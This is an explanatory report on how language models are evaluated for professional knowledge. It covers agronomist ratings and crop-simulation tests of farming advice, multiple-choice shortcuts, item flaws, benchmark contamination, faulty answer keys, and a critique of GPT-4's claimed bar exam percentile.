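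AgriGPT came first, and its lead was largest on measures of similar wording. On BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference, it scored 16.5, compared with 12.4 for Qwen2.5-max, the next best model, and 8.4 for GPT-4o. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers for correctness, relevance and other qualities, AgriGPT's total was 23.2, compared with 22.3 for Qwen2.5-max and 22.0 for GPT-4o. Even this judge was not fully independent, since Yang and colleagues had built AgriGPT from another Qwen model. A fairer test would use questions and answers from agronomists who had no part in AgriGPT's training, such as those in *AgriEval*.

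### How agronomists rated open answers

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) initiative developed five AI advisory services for small farms in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, 2026). To compare the underlying language models, agronomists in both countries wrote reference answers to 114 questions in English. They chose some of the questions themselves and took others from 28,896 that users had asked. The initiative has not published the set, which reduces the risk of contamination.

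The agronomists then rated several models' answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, usefulness for action and ease of understanding. They gave all the models very high ratings, with no statistically significant differences.

The models may have been about equally good, but the test could also have missed a difference. Suppose the agronomists rate two models on every question, and the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of one point. With 114 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√114 ≈ 0.09 points, so a real advantage of 0.1 points would usually go undetected. Very high ratings also leave little room for a better model to score higher.

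The questions may be another reason. Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write demanding questions that have one correct answer in all circumstances. The answer often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and which products are available and affordable. Any good model may be able to answer the questions that don't depend on such details. A harder test would leave out an important fact, as the urea question does, and check whether the model asks for it.

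Collis and colleagues also compared the agronomists' ratings with automatic measures. Several count shared words or word sequences, one (embedding similarity) compares the meaning of texts numerically, and the last is a language model acting as judge. Several measures correlated significantly with the agronomists' ratings, but only the judge had low to medium correlations on more than one of the five qualities. Its ratings were similar to the agronomists', though sometimes slightly lower. Collis and colleagues consider the judge a good substitute for experts in a broad assessment, but not precise enough for small differences between models.

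The correlations could be weak even if the judge is good. When experts rate almost everything highly, their ratings vary little, which can weaken the correlation with any measure. Researchers could test whether the judge recognises bad advice by adding answers with deliberate mistakes, such as ten times the correct pesticide dose.

Farmers reported problems that none of these ratings cover. In a survey of more than 800 users, half of those who had not followed the advice said they lacked money or could not get the products they needed. A third of users had some difficulty understanding the information. Some errors arose before the language model received the question. The Hindi word for paddy has more than one spelling in Latin letters, and translation programs sometimes rendered it as "money".

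### Judging advice by a simulated harvest

Researchers can use a crop simulation to evaluate advice without an answer key. APSIM, the Agricultural Production Systems sIMulator, calculates day by day how a crop grows and how water and nutrients move through the soil. It estimates the yield from a field's soil, the weather and a plan for sowing, irrigation and fertiliser, so the best plan can differ from one field or season to the next.

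*Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) used the crop simulator APSIM to test plans for growing maize in Mandya, a semi-arid area in southern India, with weather from 2015 to 2024. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a plan for the season, APSIM calculated the yield and any shortage of water or nitrogen, and DeepSeek-R1 could then revise the plan up to four times. The official recommendations produced a simulated average of 8,110 kg per hectare. The most successful method, in which the model considered three alternatives before choosing a plan, averaged 9,262 kg, or 14% more.

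In the clearest example, from 2019, a drought struck late in the season. Sowing on the official date, in mid-June, gave a simulated yield of 7,022 kg. The best method moved sowing to 15 May, so the crop finished growing before the worst of the drought and yielded 8,825 kg. An examination with "mid-June" as the correct answer would have marked 15 May wrong, despite the higher yield.

As Charan and colleagues point out, *Agri-SAGE* improves its plans with the actual weather of the whole season, but no farmer could have known in May 2019 that the drought was coming. The simplest method gives a better idea of what a model can do alone. In 2019, its first plan followed the usual timing and suffered from the drought, as the official plan did. The method reached 8,168 kg only after APSIM had shown the water shortage and the model had added mulch and changed the fertiliser. Balasubramaniam and colleagues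 also optimised for yield alone, so a plan could include five tonnes of manure per hectare without accounting for its cost.

Charan and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on *Agri-SAGE*, addressed both problems. Their system issues new advice every week, using the weather so far, a simulated seven-day forecast with realistic errors, and the weather of a similar past year for the rest of the season. It aims for profit after deducting costs and penalties for environmental damage. The table compares it with the official schedule over the 11 seasons from 2015 to 2025. Profits are in dollars adjusted for local prices.

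| Region | Yield, official schedule | Yield, weekly advice | Profit, official schedule | Profit, weekly advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated | 6,478 kg/ha | 7,461 kg/ha | $5,959/ha | $7,025/ha |
| Rainfed | 5,909 kg/ha | 7,235 kg/ha | $5,715/ha | $7,037/ha |

In the irrigated region, the weekly advice also halved nitrate leaching from the soil. In 2023 it called for one irrigation instead of six, and the simulated yield was 29% higher. Charan and colleagues write that the official schedule used about 77% more nitrogen that year, but their own figures contradict this. The schedule supplied 150 kg per hectare, while the weekly advice supplied 180 kg as urea and about 36 kg in the fertiliser applied at sowing.

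The baseline is a farmer who follows the calendar exactly and irrigates even after heavy rain. Many real farmers would skip that irrigation, so their gains from the advice would probably be smaller than those in the table. Both systems also used the same rule for choosing the sowing date, so the comparison does not test advice on when to sow.

A high simulated profit does not guarantee sensible advice either. In the full system, a language model sets upper and lower limits for each week's fertiliser and water, and an optimiser searches for the most profitable amounts within them. When Charan and colleagues removed the limits, the optimiser in one season applied more than six tonnes of nitrogen per hectare in the first week, because APSIM predicted a good profit. The simulated farm made a loss with the weather that actually followed.

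They also replaced the language model's limits with fixed ones based on the official schedule. Profit in the irrigated region rose slightly, from $7,025 to $7,200 per hectare, but the environmental penalty increased by 20%. Some doses were impractical, such as 190 kg of nitrogen at planting, which young maize cannot absorb, or less than 3 kg later in the season, which is too little to spread. Because simulated profit was higher without the language model's agronomic judgement, the gains over the official schedule are weak evidence of what the language model knows about farming.

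The simulator also limits which questions researchers can ask. Balasubramaniam and colleagues chose maize, even though rice is Mandya's main staple, because APSIM's rice models for the area were limited. The two systems deal mainly with sowing, water, fertiliser and soil, whereas farmers also ask about diseases, seed and prices. A field trial could directly test the simulation for the decisions it does cover. Farmers would follow the weekly advice on one plot and their usual practice on the next, then compare the harvests.

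## Correct answers reached without the knowledge being tested

In the finance tests, models often chose the right option without the table or case that the question depended on. This is one of several ways a model can get an item right without the knowledge it is meant to test.

> A grower notices that the oldest leaves of her maize are turning yellow from the tip along the midrib. The youngest leaves are still green. Which nutrient do the plants most probably lack?
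>
> A. Iron   B. Nitrogen   C. Calcium   D. Sulphur

The correct answer is B. Maize that runs short of nitrogen moves it from old leaves to new ones, so the old leaves turn yellow first. Iron, calcium and sulphur move much less within the plant, so a shortage of them shows first in the youngest leaves. An agronomist who knows this can answer without seeing the options.

### Answering from the options alone

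In a choices-only test, the model sees the options but not the question. Given "iron, nitrogen, calcium, sulphur", it could choose the correct answer, B (nitrogen), without diagnosing anything. It could infer that the question is about a deficiency and choose nitrogen because crops lack it most often, or it could choose nitrogen because the word is more common than the others in texts about farming.

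Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 items each from MMLU, the school science test ARC and the graduate-level test SuperGPQA. All 12 scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. On SuperGPQA, three models that had to answer without reasoning (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about the same with and without the question, so their ordinary scores could have come largely from the options. When the same models could reason first, seeing the question made a clear difference.

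The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they chose answers without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 examples from ARC by strategy. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false in themselves, looked for patterns and tried to guess the question. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the only number containing a 5. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, its question had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

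Balepur and colleagues conclude that choices-only success is not always a flaw, because reconstructing a question and answering it takes knowledge. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that picks nitrogen for a bad reason will also tend to make up a question whose answer is nitrogen, and that question is more likely to match the real one than a question built around iron. Written reasoning also does not always reflect what produced the choice, although these examples passed three standard checks. Even a model that uses real knowledge of crops to guess B has not shown that it can interpret the symptoms.

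Some shortcuts are easy to remove. One ARC item had four options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

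Choosing the option most prevalent in a text corpus can also raise scores a little above chance. For *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim retrieved Wikipedia passages related to each item's options and counted how many were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages scored up to 9.0% above the guessing rate. The items tested factual knowledge in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and school science, so the effect may differ in law, finance and agriculture.

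Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, examined how much the options alone can reveal the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after training | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
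| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |

The options reveal more about the correct answer in the two ten-option tests than in MMLU, although having more options should make guessing harder. The developers of both tests used language models to help write the items, and model-written distractors apparently differ from correct answers in ways that another model can learn. *AgriEval* also has extra distractors written by GPT-4, so a choices-only test of it would be worth running. However, the figures show how much a specially trained model can infer from the options, not how much a model relies on them in an ordinary zero-shot test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone.

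### Flawed items

A badly written item can reveal its answer. If option B read "Nitrogen, which maize moves from its older leaves to its younger ones", it would be the longest option and the only one with an explanation, and a candidate who knew nothing about maize might choose it for those reasons. Other flaws make an item harder. A candidate asked "What is wrong with the leaves?" would be unsure whether to name a symptom, a cause or a remedy.

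*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for such problems. It checks each item against 19 rules from education research. For example, an item should have one right answer, plausible wrong options, and a clear question that every option fits grammatically. The tool also searches the web for the item and looks for shortcuts in the options. It counts a shortcut only if models find the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this stricter definition reduced the share of items counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

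The team applied the tool to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the items broke at least two rules. Benchmarks based on student examinations had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. On MMLU, the average item broke about two of the 19 rules, and 12% of items had a shortcut. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) reports similar checks on Korean professional questions, including a category for items that state the correct answer in the question.

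The next table gives the average accuracy of ten models, in per cent, on items with and without each problem.

| Problem | MMLU, with | MMLU, without | All benchmarks, with | All benchmarks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item found online | 85 | 75 | 78 | 76 |
| Shortcut in the options | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| Two or more writing flaws | 77 | 83 | 75 | 84 |

Writing flaws thus lower models' scores more than they raise them. Some of the difference may have other causes, since long questions on hard subjects are probably harder both to write well and to answer. Flaws can also affect rankings. When Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues removed the items with two or more writing flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less. Removing only the items with shortcuts, or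 only those found online, did not change the ranking.

The flaw rates are rough estimates, particularly for examinations. The best single model for spotting writing flaws agreed with human annotators at 0.53 on benchmark items and 0.33 on university examination items, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Elimination and missing answers

A candidate may have forgotten what nitrogen deficiency looks like but remember that shortages of iron, calcium and sulphur start in the young leaves. The candidate can then rule out those three options and choose B, nitrogen. This takes some knowledge, but less than advising a farmer does, because an adviser has to make the diagnosis without a list of options.

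Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measure how much this helps. They take several questions on the same text or topic, pool all the options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. If the maize item were one of five, the other four might add potassium and magnesium to the list. Shortages of these also show in the old leaves, so crossing out iron, calcium and sulphur would no longer be enough. With N questions and M options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is

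(M − N)!/M!.

For five questions and 20 options, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five separate four-option items.

Pooling lowered every model's accuracy, but strong models lost little. On QuALITY, a test with long reading passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about one point. The longer list did not cause these losses. When Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, every language model scored at least as high on QuALITY as it did with ordinary multiple choice. All models answered with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, so the losses could differ with reasoning on.

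Evaluators can also replace the correct option with "none of the above". In the maize item, the candidate would then have to reject iron, calcium and sulphur, even though a lack of sulphur also turns leaves yellow. Tam, Wu and colleagues made this change to suitable MMLU items in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) and tested 28 models with zero-shot chain of thought. Most scores fell by 30–50%, and DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores fell most in business ethics and much less in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate an answer and find that it is not listed. Scores barely changed when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead.

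People have the same difficulty. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Unsuitable questions may also explain part of the models' drop. GPT-4o selected the questions, and its selection agreed with human judgement on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. Some of the questions on which they disagreed may have had a defensible answer among the remaining options.

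Results also depend on whether the model may decline to answer. Kim and Jung removed the correct option from mathematics items and told models to abstain if no option was valid. On items they had previously solved in every run, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. GPT-5 Mini did so in 42.2% of cases on MMLU items from several subjects, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. This only weakly suggests that abstaining is harder outside mathematics, because the two sets differ in more than their subjects. Raising the stated penalty for a wrong choice from 0.5 to 2 points made little difference.

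Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five correct answers from each pooled list on QuALITY and allowed models to reply "none". They also asked the same questions separately, with "none of these" printed among the options. The table shows how often models answered a question whose answer was missing, and how often they declined one whose answer was still listed.

| Model | Answer missing, pooled | Answer missing, "none" printed | Declined, pooled | Declined, "none" printed |
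|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were equally accurate, at about 75%, on questions that still listed the correct answer, but one picked a wrong option far more often than the other when the correct answer was missing. An adviser could not see this difference from an accuracy score. Printing an option to decline reduced such errors for every model, but most models then also declined more questions they could have answered.

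### Contamination

If the maize item and its key were on a revision website before a model was trained, the model might choose B because it has memorised the item. This is especially likely with published examination papers. For instance, Taiwan's Ministry of Examination posts the questions and answers of all national examinations, and Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) collected 16,493 legal items from them for *TW-LegalBench*. Students and tutors then copy questions into flashcards and study guides, and Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found many examination items online in this form.

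Developers cannot easily filter out every copy of a benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, parts of solutions and discussions of the question may remain even if a developer deletes every exact copy.

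The simplest check is to search the web for the test items, but the results depend heavily on the search. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) found 13.8% of a sample of MMLU items online, whereas *BenchMarker* found 45%. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because it came from the search service Tavily, which agreed with human searches much less well than Google did in *BenchMarker*'s comparison. Finding an item online shows only that a model could have seen it.

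Other checks look for signs of memorization in the model's behaviour. Unusually high probabilities for the text of a test item can be one, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that this signal becomes much less informative for models trained on very large amounts of text. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each item and asked models to restore it. Qwen3-235B reproduced 21.4% of the hidden options word for word, which would be hard without having seen the item, unless the missing option was an obvious one such as the next number in a series.

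They also reworded questions to describe people and things instead of naming them, and average accuracy on law fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. The drop may reflect memorization, but it is based on only about 17 law questions, and replacing a name with a description also makes a question harder.

The clearest evidence comes from models that write out test items that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment in which four base models each received some solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after answering it. The researchers counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options and the correct answer. They then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

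| Base model | MMLU items leaked | GPQA items leaked | Average score | Leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | under 0.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | under 0.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.5% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 6.9% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash falls from first place to last when the scores are recalculated. These new scores are too harsh on leaked items, because a model may know the answer to a question even if it has memorized it. A model can also remember an item without writing it out in full, so the low leak rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash do not prove that its training data were free of test items. On AGIEval, which consists of questions from admission and qualification examinations, all four models leaked between 0.9% and 3.8% of the English items.

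New or rewritten questions can show how much memorization affects scores. If the question were changed so that the grower's youngest leaves were yellow between green veins and the old leaves were still green, the answer would be iron, but a model that had memorized the original item might still choose nitrogen. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed the amounts in the rules and cases of SARA, a test of US tax law, and had a program calculate the new answers. The language models' results were unstable under these changes, and the researchers conclude that contamination had partly inflated the original scores.

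They also asked models to pick the original SARA text from a set that included paraphrases. Newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, showed more signs of contamination than older ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the paraphrases, so a capable model might have picked out the original by its style without having been trained on it.

In the Taiwanese examinations, by contrast, memorization does not seem to have raised scores much. Accuracy was about the same for each year's exams from 2020 to 2024, including exams published after some models' training had ended. If memorization had helped those models much, they should have done worse on the later exams. The results provide little evidence about the newest model tested, GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025 and could have seen the exams from all five years.

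Current models score lower on altered versions of familiar programming tasks. In a replication reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. There is still little comparable evidence for professional knowledge. *ORQA* (2026), a test of occupational knowledge, compares items based on sources from before and after each model's training, but it has few later items for the newest models. Its developers plan a separate set made only from later sources. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Thai examiners wrote new bar questions that no one had yet answered. This rules out contamination of the questions themselves, but there were only three.

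### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key usually lowers the score of a model that has the knowledge being tested. If the key wrongly gave D as the answer to the maize item, a model that correctly diagnosed a lack of nitrogen would be marked wrong, while a model that had memorized the item and its key would be marked right.

Suppose a share e of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, its expected score is

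a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3.

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.3% and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 81.0%. The gap between them shrinks only slightly, from 10 points to 9.3, but both scores are lower than the models' true accuracy.

Gema, Leang and colleagues estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of MMLU items contain an error. Fourteen experts checked 100 items from each of the 57 subjects. In professional accounting, 94 were sound, and five of the other six had no correct option. In professional law, 82 were sound, and of the other 18, two had the wrong key, 11 had more than one correct answer, and five were unclear. The law and accounting items also assume American rules without stating this.

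If each of those 11 law items has two correct options, a perfect lawyer would choose the keyed one about half the time. Together with the two wrong keys, this would limit the lawyer's score to about 92%, even if the lawyer answered every unclear item correctly. A much higher score from a model on the same items would be suspicious.

Gema and colleagues noticed that models did at least as well on the faulty law items as on the sound ones, and suggest memorization as a possible reason. But most of the faulty items have several correct answers, so a model can match the answer key without having seen it. The sample is also too small to rank the models reliably. Qwen2 72B rose from tenth to second in law when only sound items counted, but with 82 items the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the models' scores were close together.

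When models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key may be at fault, but a reviewer who relies on their agreement could replace a correct key with a wrong one. In one Taiwanese item, a widowed father gives one son 1.5 million dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a business. He dies soon afterwards and leaves 3 million. Eleven of 13 models gave the first son half of the 3 million. The key correctly gives him 2.25 million, because Taiwanese law counts a gift for starting a business as an advance on the inheritance, but not a gift for study. The sons therefore share 4.5 million equally, and the second has already received 1.5 million of his half.

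### The case for multiple choice and how to repair it

Multiple choice is still worth using despite these problems. It is easy to mark, and two evaluators with the same replies and key will arrive at the same score, whereas graders of written answers often disagree. The format can also test more than recall. To answer the maize item as intended, a candidate has to connect symptoms with the way nutrients move in a plant.

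Test scores can be very consistent even when models rely on shortcuts, because a model that exploits them on one item will probably exploit them on the next. Tam and colleagues calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's items separate strong candidates from weak ones and has a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.93 or more in every group of subjects, including when "none of the above" was correct. But their 28 models ranged from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, and almost any test looks consistent when the models differ that much.

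Having a language model rewrite flawed items does not reliably fix them. *BenchMarker* gave GPT-5.2 a list of the flaws in TruthfulQA items and asked it to correct them. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new flaw. MMLU-Pro has a similar problem. Its additional distractors made the test harder, but according to the *BenchMarker* tool, the share of items with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the answer was "zero" and a distractor was "does not change".

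Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the options. The model would receive only the question about the maize and write an answer, such as "The crop is short of N". A second model would then check whether this matches the reference answer, "nitrogen". This comparison requires knowing that N stands for nitrogen, but no agronomy.

On mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers reliably, a small model that compared each answer with a reference agreed with the program at 0.97 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, judging the answers without a reference, reached 0.72. Results from a multiple-choice version of the same problems agreed with the program at 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the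 options were removed, and the best model reached 60%. Matching answers to a reference cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

The method works only for questions that have one correct answer and make sense without the options. More than half of the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond items that Chandak and colleagues examined did not meet these conditions, and the remaining items were skewed towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

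When the answer options are removed from questions in professional fields, the questions most likely to become unusable are those that test judgement. "Which nutrient do the plants most probably lack?" can still be used without options. "Which of the following is the tenant's best argument?" is harder to convert because a lawyer could think of several good arguments that the question writer left out. Someone would have to list every acceptable answer in advance or grade the model's answer against a rubric.

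## Pass marks, percentiles and comparison with human candidates

Even if the items are sound, a score of 76% on bar examination questions means little unless the reader knows how people score on them. Evaluators usually supply one of three human reference points. A pass mark is the lowest score that earns a candidate the qualification. A percentile is the percentage of a group of candidates who scored lower. An expert baseline is the average score of qualified people on the same questions.

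A model that scores 70 on an examination with a pass mark of 60 has passed. If half of the candidates score below 70, the model ranks at the 50th percentile. If experienced practitioners average 82, it is 12 points below their average.

The pass shows only that the licensing body would have accepted this score from a person, and it would also have accepted a 61. The percentile depends on who else took the examination, and a mediocre score can be in the top 10% of a weak group. The expert baseline comes closest to a comparison with the profession, but it requires enough experts in the right specialities, and LEXam had only one student and one lawyer. Experts may also have forgotten parts of the syllabus that they never use, so a model can beat them on those parts by recalling the syllabus better, without being a better practitioner.

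### GPT-4 and the "top 10%"

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which is scored out of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, depending on the state.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The score was 298, but Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the experiment, gave it as 297 in their final account, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68% for students on the bar examiners' practice platform. OpenAI checked and reported that the questions were not in GPT-4's training data.

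OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at the top 10% figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a possible source in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, where a footnote refers to a percentile chart from a recent examination. The bar examiners publish no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Examination. Unofficial estimates rely mostly on old charts from Illinois, which used its own similar examination until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

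Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. On the state's July chart, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time candidates and among the first-time candidates who passed.

| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written part |
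|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

### Calculating the percentile

Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, so he needed only their mean and standard deviation. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part. The examiners scale the written part to have about the same average, which gives a mean of 2 × 143.8 = 287.6 for the whole examination.

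He derived the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who fail there:

σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with the failing share below it. Martínez doesn't report the standard deviation, but his percentiles imply that it is about 35. With New York's pass mark of 266, this corresponds to a failure rate of about 27%.

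GPT-4's score is then (298 − 287.6)/35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, and 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. They make up 31% of the distribution, so the new percentile is

(0.62 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.45.

The paper also gives this figure as the 48th percentile. Its table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the discrepancy may come from rounding up GPT-4's score.

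The mean is national, but the failure rate is from New York, whose candidates may differ from the average. This has little effect on GPT-4's rank among all first-time candidates, which would be the 64th percentile with a standard deviation of 30 and the 60th with one of 40. Among those who passed, the same change would lower its rank from the 49th percentile to the 41st.

The estimate that GPT-4 was at the 15th percentile among people who passed is probably too low for the written part. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on that part. But a candidate with 130 on the written part and 145 on multiple choice would pass with 275, and GPT-4 scored higher than that candidate on the written part, with 140. If scores on the two parts have a correlation of 0.7, which is only an assumption, GPT-4 would be at about the 20th percentile. Most people who passed would still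 have done better than GPT-4 on the written part, provided its answers were marked correctly.

### Doubts about the essay marks

Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a licensed lawyer, marked GPT-4's written answers together and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6. They compared the answers with samples by successful candidates, which the examiners describe as neither average nor necessarily perfect. Martínez objects that official graders are trained, follow detailed guidelines for each question and first mark 30 practice essays to align their standards. They also don't know whose work they are reading. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce this process, but say that they marked conservatively and that other reviewers who saw selected answers gave marks at least as high.

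GPT-4 also had an easier task than a human candidate. Katz and colleagues split the essay questions and gave the model one subquestion at a time, because this led to more detailed answers. A candidate gets the whole question and has to divide 30 minutes among its parts.

The conversion to points is also doubtful. An average of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and GPT-4's 140 points are 70% of 200. In a real examination, the value of 4.2 would depend on how well other candidates wrote, so 140 points could be too high or too low. If the other candidates averaged 3.8, an answer worth 4.2 would be above average and earn more than about 144 points, but if they averaged 4.5, it would earn less.

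The claim that GPT-4 passed is much more secure than any claim about its rank. According to Martínez, scoring nine points lower on the written part would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile on that part among first-time candidates and below the 5th among those who passed. But GPT-4 would have had to lose more than 28 points to fall below 270.

### The effect of the prompt, and the researchers' reply

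Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part with the original prompts and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6%. He then tried a minimal prompt, "Please answer the following question", and a detailed one with several solved examples and explanations.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Percentile, first-time candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, zero-shot | 70.9% | 64th |
| Original, zero-shot | 75.6% | 79th |
| Detailed, with solved examples | 79.5% | 87th |

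The original prompts already told GPT-4 to answer as if taking the bar exam and specified the answer format. About half of the 8.6-point gain therefore came without solved examples. The wording of a zero-shot prompt alone changed GPT-4's percentile rank by 15 points.

Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that Katz and Bommarito stood by their 90th-percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had disregarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason is a reply to the objection that most February candidates are repeating the examination. Martínez's estimate for first-time candidates is better for a comparison with new law graduates, although it relies on the same uncertain essay marks.

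### Bar questions in 2026

Models newer than GPT-4 get far more of the multiple-choice questions right. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026) reports 93.5% for GPT-5.2, 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a 200-question practice examination from the bar examiners. Katz and colleagues probably used the same examination, so GPT-4's 75.7% is a reasonable comparison. Descrybe sells a legal AI system, which answered all 200 questions correctly, and concedes that any of the systems may have been trained on the questions. Newer models have since replaced the three general-purpose models.

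If we extrapolate from Martínez's conversions, 93.5% would be a scaled score of about 187 out of 200, at the 99th percentile of first-time candidates. Percentiles hardly distinguish between models at this level. The remaining mistakes are more informative. Of the three models' 52 wrong answers, 49 had assertive reasoning with no sign of doubt. A user who knows only that the model is in the top 1% cannot tell which answers to check. Bar questions can still help developers track a model's progress, and *Thomson* (2026), a Thomson Reuters paper on the further training of frontier models, includes 608 of them among its tests.

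Percentiles also change when the human candidates do. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) cites examiners' figures showing that the average on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. If the standard deviation was about 17.7, as Martínez's tables imply, a model that scored 158 both times would have appeared to improve from the 81st to the 84th percentile.

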